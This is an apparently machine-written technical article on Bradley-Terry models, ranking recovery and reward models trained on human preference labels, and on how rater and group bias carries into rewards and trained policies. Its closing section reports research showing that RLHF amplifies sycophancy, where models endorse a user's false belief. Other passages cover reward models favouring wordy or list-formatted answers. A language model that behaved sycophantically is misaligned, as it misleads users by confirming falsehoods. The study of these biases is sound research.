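# Do corrections for group bias in Bradley-Terry rankings work for reward models trained on human preference labels?

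## The Bradley-Terry model in ranking and in reward modelling

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that turns pairwise comparisons into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and people have used it to rank sports teams and, more recently, chatbots. AI developers also use it to train reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's responses, giving higher scores to the kind people preferred. Both uses can start from human judgments, and the judges may favour one group over another. Researchers who study rankings have developed several corrections for this bias. Whether these corrections work in reward models is much less clear, partly because "group" usually refers to different people there.

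The model gives every item i a score r_i. A rater is a person who says which of two items is better, and the chance that a rater picks item i over item j is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Suppose one essay has a score of 3 and another has a score of 2. The gap is 1, so the first essay's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the model's predictions (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025, revised November 2026).

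### Ranking a fixed set and training a reward model

The older use, ranking recovery, is to order a fixed set of items by estimating a score for each from noisy and incomplete comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of a chatbot arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots and vote for one. The arena ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot took part in over 26,000 on average. With that much data, it is easy to estimate a separate score for each chatbot, and nobody needs a score for a chatbot that has never competed.

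Reward modelling is harder because the items are responses to prompts, and nearly all the responses a reward model will score are new. It also has fewer comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. At that rate, the 130 chatbots would have had 65 comparisons in total. Estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

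Developers get round this by computing the score from the text. They take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, r(x, y), for response y to prompt x. They then train it on pairs in which a rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, and minimise

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}}$$

This loss is 0.31 if the network scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, and the network applies what it has learned to text that no rater has seen. Some newer reward models are generative, meaning that they write a critique of a response before scoring it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open dataset of human comparisons, also covers these models. Lambert still calls the Bradley-Terry kind the most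 common.

The scores in a ranking are the end product. A company reads the list and hires from the top of it. A reward model's scores go on to steer another system, the policy, which is the language model that developers train to produce responses with high reward. They do this by reinforcement learning: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this process:

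$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the starting model's probability for the response, and β sets how strongly training favours higher reward. If two responses are equally likely under the starting model and their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy produces the higher-reward response 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as often when β is 5. Halpern and colleagues warn that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow in this way.

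Developers can also leave the language model as it is and use best-of-n, which samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The size of the lead doesn't matter, so the user sees the top-scoring response even if it leads by only 0.01.

### What "group" can mean

*Whose?*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, uses the example of peer review to distinguish the people who supply preferences from the people who are affected by the results. Reviewers judge papers, and authors have their papers accepted or rejected. Preference data for language models need more distinctions, because "group" can refer to the candidate being judged, the rater, the person a prompt is about, or the dialect or style of a response.

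Work on group bias in ranking focuses on the people or things being ranked. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, imagine a hiring platform that shows outside experts pairs of CVs and asks which is stronger. The platform ranks all candidates from the answers, and candidates from certain demographic groups keep coming out low. Female candidates would be an item group, meaning a group within the things being compared. A correction tries to move the women whom the experts underrated back up the list. It can do so without any information about the experts. Ahnert and colleagues designed their study for that situation because many real platforms don't record which expert judged which pair.

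In work on diverse raters, the groups consist of the people making the comparisons, rather than the candidates being compared. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people prefer a reply that speaks to their faith, and others prefer a secular one. Neither reply is treated unfairly in the way a candidate can be. If a developer added a fixed bonus to every spiritual reply, as one might for underrated CVs, the religious raters would get more of what they like and the secular raters would get less.

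Unlike in the hiring example, a single constant for each group can't describe bias against the person a prompt is about, because both responses answer the same prompt. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot how to handle an employee who is often late, and mentions that the employee is an immigrant. If raters mark down anything to do with immigrants by a fixed amount, that amount comes off both scores and cancels out of the difference. Prejudice can still affect the labels, but only by changing which response raters choose, for example by leading them to prefer the harsher one.

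Dialect bias is closer to the bias in the CV rankings. If raters mark down every reply written in African American English, they are penalising items for their group, as the hiring experts did. Style bias works the same way. Lambert lists wordiness and formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models. Long answers aren't a group that is owed fairness, but the arithmetic is the same, so style bias is the most natural place to try a ranking correction on a reward model.

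### Bias relative to a true score

Ahnert and colleagues give each candidate two scores. The true score is the candidate's actual skill. The perceived score is the true score plus a group offset, the constant amount by which a rater over- or underrates every member of a group. Raters choose between candidates by perceived score. Suppose a woman and a man both have a true score of 2, and raters underrate women by 1. Based on their true scores, she should win half of their comparisons, but she wins 27%.

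Comparisons carry information only about perceived scores. Unbiased raters would produce the same 27% if the woman's true score were 1 point lower. The same holds for whole groups, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because bias and a real difference in true scores predict identical data. Telling them apart requires information or an assumption from outside the comparisons. This line of work uses the equal-groups assumption ("We're All Equal" in the sources), under which true scores do not differ systematically between item groups. Given that assumption, a systematic gap between men's and women's perceived scores must come from bias, and a method can try to remove it.

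The assumption can be false, as it was for a set of photographs that Ahnert and colleagues used, in which crowdworkers had picked the older-looking of two faces. The women in the photographs were younger on average than the men, so the researchers cut the set to 2,403 women and 2,403 men with matching ages before they applied any fairness method. In the matched set, raters still saw women as younger than men of the same age. This is clearly bias, because a birth date determines how old someone was when a picture was taken. Skill at a job is harder to measure, but it still makes sense to say that an expert misjudged a candidate.

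The reply to the grieving user has no equivalent of a birth date, and two raters can disagree about it without either making an error. A true score defined as the average opinion would depend on who gets asked. The Bradley-Terry gap is about 0.85 in favour of the secular reply if 70% of raters prefer it, and zero if the developer recruits a pool that splits evenly. Developers usually fit pooled labels, treating the preferences of many raters as if one person had given them all. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this "does not recover a neutral 'human preference'".

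The usual justification for the Bradley-Terry model in reward modelling assumes that raters have no shared bias. According to Sun and colleagues, it supposes that every response has a true value, that each rater sees that value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between a rater's biases on two responses is random and averages zero. If most raters lean the same way, whether from prejudice or considered preference, the assumption fails. Halpern and colleagues say this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one truth.

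Some prompts have one correct answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which is clearly the rater's error. Preference datasets usually mix such prompts with ones like the prompt about grief, and rarely label which are which.

### How developers collect preference pairs

Lambert describes a typical arrangement in which a rater chats with a model, sees two responses and marks which is better, often on a five- or eight-point scale. Developers then reduce the mark to a winner and a loser. Labs commonly buy these labels from specialist vendors, which deliver them in weekly batches, and some apps also collect choices from ordinary users. Language models now supply some of the labels too. The proportions of human and AI labels used for the latest models are not public.

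Companies publish little about their raters. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the published documents for six model families from five companies. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported about 40 contractors, 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Anthropic's paper from the same year reported raters who all lived in the United States, 68% of them White. For GPT-4 and its successors, Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI chose its raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites this work for the claim that major developers virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds after 2022, and recommends that they release preferences rater by rater. Companies may well keep rater identities in their own files, but outsiders mostly get labels that do not record which rater gave them. For example, the helpfulness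 and harmlessness data that Anthropic released contain 169,352 comparisons by Zhang and colleagues' count, and these cannot be sorted by rater.

PRISM is the best-known public dataset that keeps rater identity. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models, producing 8,011 conversations. Participants first completed a survey on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and country, and described their values in their own words. They then wrote a prompt, received up to four responses from different models, and rated each on a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree. A pseudonymous ID links every rating to the rater's profile. Fitting a Bradley-Terry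 model requires turning the ratings into pairs in which the higher-rated response wins, so four responses with different ratings give six pairs.

PRISM has limits that matter for comparing groups. All participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) counts 892 White raters and 12 Middle Eastern ones among the 1,303 PRISM raters it covers. Participants also wrote their own prompts, and only one person rated the responses to each, so two rater groups never judge the same pair. An apparent difference in taste may therefore partly reflect what people chose to ask about. A later dataset by Zhang and colleagues, Community Alignment, helps with this problem because at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. It has 233,319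 comparisons from 3,603 identifiable raters in five countries.

Ranking researchers designed their corrections for cases where raters ranked some candidates below their true position. In reward modelling, raters compare responses instead of candidates. These raters may want different things, there is often no true order, and most public data includes no record of who the raters were. Which of the corrections still work under these conditions, and what do they correct?

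## How scores are estimated from comparisons

Most corrections for group bias change the calculation that turns comparisons into scores, so whether they work for reward models depends on how that calculation is done. Ranking researchers mainly use either maximum likelihood, which gives each item its own score, or a random walk method called Rank Centrality. Developers of reward models also use maximum likelihood, but a neural network computes all the scores from text.

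### Maximum likelihood with one score per item

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. These scores minimise the reward-model loss given earlier, summed over all comparisons, with each item's score as a free parameter instead of a network output.

Suppose raters compare three essays, A, B and C, 15 times per pair. A beats B 10 times, B beats C 10 times, and A beats C 12 times. If all three scores start at zero, the model predicts that each essay will win 15 of its 30 comparisons. A won 22 and C won 8, so the algorithm raises A's score and lowers C's. It stops when every essay's predicted wins match its actual wins, which happens here at scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Adding the same number to every score wouldn't change the predictions, so researchers usually make the scores sum to zero. The gap of 0.69 between A and B gives A a 67% chance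 of winning, or 10 wins in 15. The gap of 1.39 between A and C gives A an 80% chance, or 12 wins in 15.

Some sets of comparisons don't determine a unique, finite set of scores. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe two ways this can happen. If nobody compares the items in one set with the items in another, all the scores in one set can move up or down together without affecting the loss, and more comparisons within each set won't settle the order between them. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always reduces the loss, so its best score is infinite. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a unique, finite solution exists only if, however the items are divided into two sets, each set contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

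Before ranking the NASCAR drivers of the 2002 season in *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) had to remove four who had finished last in every race they entered. A driver who loses every comparison has no finite best-fitting score. A common remedy is to add a small penalty for scores far from zero, which keeps every score finite.

Comparisons between very unequal items are also less useful. Bong and Rinaldo's analysis weights each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the stronger item's chance of winning. The weight is 0.25 for two equal items and about 0.007 for a score gap of 5, so about 38 lopsided comparisons provide as much information as one even comparison.

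### Rank Centrality

Negahban and colleagues proposed Rank Centrality as a faster way to estimate the same scores. It is the main spectral method, meaning that it reads scores off an eigenvector of a matrix built from the comparisons. The method starts from a comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that raters compared. An imaginary walker then moves around the graph, usually from losers to winners. The chance of moving from item i to item j in one step is

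$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \times (\text{share of their comparisons that } j \text{ won})$$

where d_max is the largest number of opponents that any item has. If the walker doesn't move, it stays at i for that step. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. These shares make up the stationary distribution.

In the essay example, each essay has two opponents, so the walker moves from C to A with probability ½ × 12/15 = 0.4 and from A to C with probability ½ × 3/15 = 0.1. In the long run it spends 4/7 of its time at A, 2/7 at B and 1/7 at C. The logarithms of these shares differ by 0.69 between A and B and between B and C, as do the maximum likelihood scores.

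The match follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. Write w_i for e raised to the power r_i, so that j beats i with probability w_j / (w_i + w_j). If the observed shares equal these probabilities, then

$$w_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \cdot \frac{w_i w_j}{w_i + w_j} = w_j P_{ji}$$

Swapping i and j leaves the middle expression unchanged. So if the walker's chance of being at each item is proportional to w, the walker is as likely to go from i to j as from j to i. This condition, called detailed balance, holds for every pair, so each item's probability stays the same from one step to the next, and the distribution is stationary. On a connected graph it is the only stationary distribution. The walker's long-run share of time at item i is therefore proportional to the exponential of the item's score, and taking logarithms gives the Bradley-Terry scores up to a constant.

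Rank Centrality gives more credit for beating strong opponents. In Negahban and colleagues' data on one-day international cricket, England and Scotland both won 60% of their matches, but the method ranked England third of 16 teams and Scotland twelfth. But it can misrank items that have few comparisons. In the NASCAR data, it ranked P. J. Jones first of 83 drivers because of a single race in which he finished fourth. Pulling every pair's record towards an even split moved him to eleventh.

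With a finite number of comparisons, the observed shares are noisy and so are the scores. Negahban and colleagues proved that on a connected graph, if raters compare each linked pair k times and k is large enough, then with high probability

$$\frac{\lVert \pi - \tilde{\pi} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{\pi} \rVert} \le \frac{C\, b^{5/2} \kappa}{\xi} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{k\, d_{\max}}}$$

Here π is the estimated distribution over n items, π̃ is the true one, and C is a constant. The ratio of the largest w to the smallest is b, and κ is the ratio of the largest number of opponents to the smallest. The spectral gap, ξ, measures how well connected the graph is. It is large if a walk that moves to a random neighbour at each step, regardless of the results, soon reaches a position that depends little on where it started.

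Suppose a hiring platform compares engineers with engineers and nurses with nurses, but only one engineer with one nurse. The walker rarely crosses between the two professions, so ξ is close to zero. The ranking within each profession may be good, but how engineers rank against nurses depends on a single pair. According to the bound, halving ξ doubles the possible error, and it takes four times as many comparisons to offset this.

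If the platform picks pairs at random, ξ stays well above zero and slightly more than n log n comparisons are enough. Fewer random comparisons would probably leave the graph disconnected, and then no method could recover the full order. Maximum likelihood has a similar requirement. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood had almost the same error, close to the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimators, and that Rank Centrality was about ten times faster.

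Both methods estimate the scores that raters acted on, including any bias, so the choice between them matters little for fairness. Ahnert and colleagues tested Rank Centrality alongside GNNRank, which applies a neural network to the comparison graph, and Fairness-Aware PageRank, a random walk that spends equal time on each group.

### Why these methods fail on reward data

The chatbot arena has far more comparisons than it needs, and the face photographs that Ahnert and colleagues used also have enough. Reward data, where Sun and colleagues count one comparison per response, has far too few. The last row of the table gives the figures for 100,000 responses. The last column gives only the rough size of the requirement because it leaves out constant factors.

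| Data | Items (n) | Comparisons | Comparisons per item | n log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arena | 130 | 1.7 million | 26,000 | 630 |
| Photographs | 9,150 | 250,249 | 55 | 83,000 |
| Reward data | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1 | 1,150,000 |

The comparison graph for the reward data consists of 50,000 separate pairs. Choosing the pairs differently wouldn't connect all the items, because connecting n items takes at least n − 1 comparisons and the reward data has only n/2.

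In Rank Centrality, the walker moves from the loser of one of these pairs to the winner and stays there, because the winner has no other opponent and has never lost. It therefore ends up at the winner of whichever pair it started in. Any probability distribution over the 50,000 winners is stationary, so no unique stationary distribution exists to determine the scores.

Maximum likelihood with free scores does no better, because it makes the gap within each pair infinite and leaves the order between pairs undetermined. Penalizing large scores would produce finite numbers, and so would a random walk that sometimes jumps to a random item, as in PageRank. But either method would give every winner one score and every loser another, so the scores would add no information to the labels.

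Some reward data has more comparisons per prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) reports that for InstructGPT, a rater ranked K responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. But no comparisons link different prompts, and the top response in each ranking wins all its comparisons. Having ten people judge the same responses, as in the Community Alignment dataset, makes it possible to estimate scores within a prompt, but it doesn't link different prompts either.

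### Fitting a reward model

Reward models avoid the problem because their scores aren't free parameters. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that the model is a special case of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. In ordinary ranking, each item has its own input, which is 1 if the item is first in the comparison, −1 if it is second and 0 if it isn't being compared. The fitted weights are the scores.

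A reward model replaces these inputs with features of the text. If φ(x, y) is a list of features of response y to prompt x, and θ is a list of weights, the reward is θ · φ(x, y) and

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot (\phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2))}}$$

Statisticians call this Bradley-Terry regression, which Sun and colleagues trace to a 1973 paper by Springall. Sports analysts use it to predict how a new team will do from information such as its funding and the players it has signed.

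Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of responses, each pair on a different prompt. In each pair, one response contains a worked example and the other doesn't, and the two are otherwise alike. If the response with the example wins 80 times, the fitted weight for worked examples is log(80/20), or 1.39. The model will score a new response 1.39 points higher if it contains a worked example, even though no rater has seen that response. The 100 comparisons are too few to estimate a separate score for each of the 200 responses, since each response appears only once, but they are enough to estimate one shared weight.

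Zhu and colleagues proved how accurate such weights are when the features are fixed and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. With d features and n comparisons, the error is at most about √(d/n), multiplied by a constant. The number of responses doesn't appear in this formula. However, the error is measured using the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\phi(x_i, y_{i1}) - \phi(x_i, y_{i2})\big)\big(\phi(x_i, y_{i1}) - \phi(x_i, y_{i2})\big)^{\top}$$

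which records how the features differ within pairs. The bound controls only the combinations of features that vary in this way. If each item has its own input, as in ordinary ranking, Σ becomes the matrix that Bong and Rinaldo use to describe the comparison graph (its Laplacian). So the two kinds of data have equivalent requirements. Two items in a ranking need a chain of comparisons between them, and a feature in a reward model needs to differ within some of the pairs. If every reply in the data is in standard English, the comparisons contain no information about how raters would treat a reply in African American English. The network will still give such a reply a score, based on whatever other features it has.

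Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so features of the prompt never differ within a pair. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss. If a reward model gives 5 to an answer about tax and 3 to a poem written for another prompt, this doesn't mean that people would prefer the tax answer.

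Sun and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare responses to different prompts. They argue that such responses tend to differ more in quality, so raters should make fewer mistakes. In their experiments, with 40,000 labels, models trained on these comparisons did better than models trained on same-prompt comparisons, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the experiments don't show whether people can sensibly compare a tax answer with a poem. The change would also make scoring less fair, because a fixed penalty for any prompt that mentions immigrants would no longer cancel out, as it does when both responses answer the same prompt.

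Zhu and colleagues treat the features as given, but a real reward model usually learns them too. Sun and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which a neural network computes the reward from an embedding, a fixed list of numbers representing the prompt and response. They assume that the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, that the network is suitably large and training gets close to the best fit, and that few comparisons have a nearly certain winner. Under these conditions, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Over most of the embedding space, the differences between its rewards also approach the true differences, so the network recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. The "true" reward here is the one implied by the raters' choices, so it includes any bias they share.

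The theorem promises very slow progress when embeddings are long. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its bound on the error in the probabilities shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}$$

where d is the length of the embedding, β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α, which is at most 1, is higher when lopsided comparisons are rarer. If β is 2, α is 1 and d is 1,000, collecting ten times as many comparisons lowers the bound by only about 1%. In Zhu and colleagues' linear case, it lowers the bound on the weights by about two-thirds. Reward models do learn from datasets of ordinary size, so the worst case is presumably not typical.

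A reward model that fits well on average may still be a poor guide for choosing responses. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward stays clearly worse than the best policy, however many comparisons there are. This can happen when some responses are rare in the data, because their rewards are poorly estimated and the policy will pick one whose estimate is too high by chance. Zhu and colleagues propose lowering the estimated rewards of responses that the data covers poorly. This could itself disadvantage an item group that seldom appears in the data, such as replies in a minority dialect.

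### Order and size of rewards

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only order consistency, which means that whenever one response has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher estimated reward. In their view, the model doesn't need to get the differences between rewards right. For example, cubing every reward would change the predicted probabilities but not the order.

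This led them to a simpler method. They trained a classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, without showing it the other response, and used the classifier's output as the reward. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, again with simulated raters. The classifier generally did better, but the Bradley-Terry model was ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. They tested each reward model by best-of-n with 500 responses, where only the order of the scores matters.

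Policy training also uses the sizes of the rewards. If two responses are equally likely before training and have rewards of 1 and 2, the ideal trained policy is 2.7 times as likely to produce the second when β is 1. Cubing the rewards changes them to 1 and 8, which raises the factor to about 1,100.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats a good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference, but training on Bradley-Terry rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by ten. Wang and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference as the reward, which reduces the factor to 1.01 and keeps the order of the responses to each prompt. In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this reward produced better policies than the untransformed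 one.

Rewards can also be too close together. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can put every pair in the right order and still train a policy extremely slowly if the responses the policy is likely to write all get similar rewards, because training then has little to distinguish them. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of these rewards, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. In some of their experiments, a policy trained on an imperfect reward model with more widely spread rewards did better than one trained on the true reward.

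A correction that produces only a new order, as re-ranking does, could therefore be enough for best-of-n. For policy training, a developer would have to turn the corrected order back into numbers. One method, described in *InfAlign* (2024), replaces each reward with a value between 0 and 1 that depends only on the response's rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Any two reward models that agree on the order then give the policy identical rewards. The gaps between rewards depend on how often the starting model produces each response, and no longer on how strongly raters preferred one response to another.

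## How rater bias passes into scores and rewards

If all raters share the same group offsets, their choices follow an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in which the perceived score s_i = t_i + o_i replaces the true score t_i, where o_i is the offset for item i's group. Biased comparisons fit this model as well as unbiased ones would, so checking the fit can't reveal the bias.

### Rankings reproduce the perceived scores

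With enough comparisons on a connected graph, maximum likelihood recovers the perceived scores, up to an added constant, because no other scores predict the observed win rates. Rank Centrality recovers the same scores. Its detailed balance condition holds when the walker's share of time at each item is proportional to e^{s_i}, which equals e^{t_i} times e^{o_i}. An offset of −1 therefore cuts an item's weight to 37% of its value without the offset, before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

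| Item | True score | Offset | Perceived score | Share of walker's time | Share without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

B ties with C, although it is as good as A.

Collecting more comparisons makes the estimated gap more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose A and B have a true gap of 0, but raters perceive a gap of 1. A typical 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.56 to 1.44 after 100 comparisons and from 0.96 to 1.04 after 10,000. The error bound that Negahban and colleagues proved for Rank Centrality also shrinks with more data, but it limits the distance between the estimated scores and the scores that generated the comparisons, which here are the perceived ones.

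The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains when such an effect can be separated from the scores. If an item has the same property in every comparison, its score can absorb the property's effect, and separating the two requires an extra constraint. Home advantage in football is easier to estimate because each team plays some matches at home and others away. A female candidate is female in all her comparisons, so separating an offset shared by every rater from her score requires a constraint such as the equal-groups assumption.

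Ahnert and colleagues found this effect in simulations with 400 candidates in two equal groups. They lowered the perceived scores of one group until members of the other could expect to win 75% of comparisons. Rank Centrality, GNNRank and a simpler method that counts wins and losses all ignore group membership, and they ranked too many members of the favoured group near the top. Selecting three times as many candidates from the underrated group for comparison led Rank Centrality to push members of that group to both ends of the ranking. This looked like an improvement at first, but the apparent benefit faded as comparisons accumulated.

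### Raters with different offsets

Real raters are unlikely to share one offset. Suppose half of them overrate a group's items by 2, the other half have no bias, and all of them compare an item from that group with an equally good item from outside it. The biased raters pick the group's item 88% of the time and the others pick it 50% of the time, so it wins 69% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model fits this with a gap of 0.80, which is smaller than the average offset of 1. If every rater had an offset of 1, the group's item would win 73% of comparisons.

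The fitted gap is smaller because the logistic curve flattens out. A rater who already picks one item 88% of the time has little room to pick it more often. Even if the biased half always chose the group's item, that item would win only 75% of comparisons, so the fitted gap cannot exceed 1.10, however large their offset is.

The apparent offset also varies with the true gap between the two items. It is 0.80 when they are equal, 1.20 when the favoured item is 2 points worse, and 0.61 when it is 2 points better, so subtracting one constant from the whole group's scores can't undo the bias. The pooled labels no longer follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the fitted scores depend on which pairs the raters saw. If they saw every pair equally often, maximum likelihood ranks the items by average win rate, a rule known as the Borda count.

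Opposite biases among raters cancel only partly. Suppose half the raters overrate a group by 2 points and half underrate it by 2. Two equal items from different groups still each win half the time, but an item that is truly 2 points better than one from the other group appears only 1.05 points better. Gaps between items in the same group keep their full size.

Fang and colleagues call this kind of data a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. In principle, anonymous labels can sometimes reveal the separate types of rater. Fang and colleagues cite a proof that, with two types, this is possible for almost all scores when there are at least five items and the data cover every pair. Reward data have only about one comparison per response, so they fall far short of covering every pair.

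### Which biases survive in a reward model

Sun and colleagues write a rater's perceived reward as r(x, y) + b(x, y, a), where b is the bias of rater a. It helps to split the bias into three parts:

$$b(x, y, a) = c_a + d_a(x) + v_a \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

The first part is the same for every response the rater sees, the second depends only on the prompt, and the third depends on features of the response. When a rater compares two responses to one prompt, the first two parts appear on both sides and cancel. If the true reward is θ · φ(x, y), the perceived difference is

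$$(\theta + v_a) \cdot \big(\phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2)\big)$$

A generous rater in PRISM who adds 10 points to every rating therefore produces the same pairs as a stricter rater with the same tastes. If all raters share the same v, the reward model learns the weights θ + v, and we can't tell from the comparisons how much of that sum is θ and how much is v.

Suppose raters pick the response with a bulleted list 62% of the time when two responses are otherwise equally good. The fitted weight for lists is then 0.5, so the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of every response with a list, including responses on subjects that no rater saw.

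Reward models do have such preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models used as judges for biases toward length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. To find the source of these biases, the study examined the training data of widely used reward models, and it concluded that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in that data. Bias can also have other sources. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models are sensitive to the writing styles of particular model families, and warns that a reward model may favour the style of the language model it was built from.

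It is often unclear how much of a preference for longer responses is bias, because some questions deserve a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of two methods for weakening the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. In the notation above, the methods removed part of θ along with v.

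### What policy training does with the error

The ideal trained policy given earlier weights each response by e^{βr}, where β = 1/λ and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward model overrates a response by b, the response's weight is multiplied by e^{b/λ}, and so are its odds against any correctly scored response to the same prompt. With b = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the factor is about 148, so a preference that shows up in 62% of raters' choices can become much stronger in the policy. For example, the starting model might use a list in 10% of its responses. If the reward model overrates those responses by 0.5, and responses with and without lists otherwise earn the same rewards, the trained policy uses a list 94% of the time. With λ = 1, it would use one 15% of the time.

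Training amplifies real differences in quality by the same rule. If a response without a list is truly better by 1 point, it still leads by 0.5 after the bias, and training still favours it strongly. The bias does the most damage when the responses are nearly equal in quality or the better one leads by less than b.

### From raters' preferences to sycophancy

Agreement with the user depends on both the prompt and the response, so a preference for it doesn't cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces this preference from the raters to the finished policy. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training process described above.) The paper defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat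 without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. An agreeing response confirms this, and a correcting response says that muscle can't turn into fat.

They first analyze the reward model, defining B as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response across all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. If the raters' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any reward, the fitted reward gap in each pair equals the raters' log-odds. Agreeing responses therefore score B higher than correcting ones on average. As with rankings, the fitted scores reproduce the raters' preferences.

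Agreeing responses can win most of their comparisons with corrections even when B isn't positive. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses each beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% win only 5% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 53% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because the heavy losses count for more in log-odds.

The exact match also fails when the choices don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, as happens with mixed raters. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They proved that the gap still has the right sign if B is large enough relative to the model's error. For example, if all actual and predicted win rates are between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, agreement is guaranteed to get more reward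 whenever B is above 0.22.

The second half concerns the policy. If the starting model agrees with the false belief in a share p of its responses, the ideal trained policy changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{βr} over agreeing and correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. Sycophancy grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the starting model never agrees with the belief, p is zero and training has nothing to amplify.

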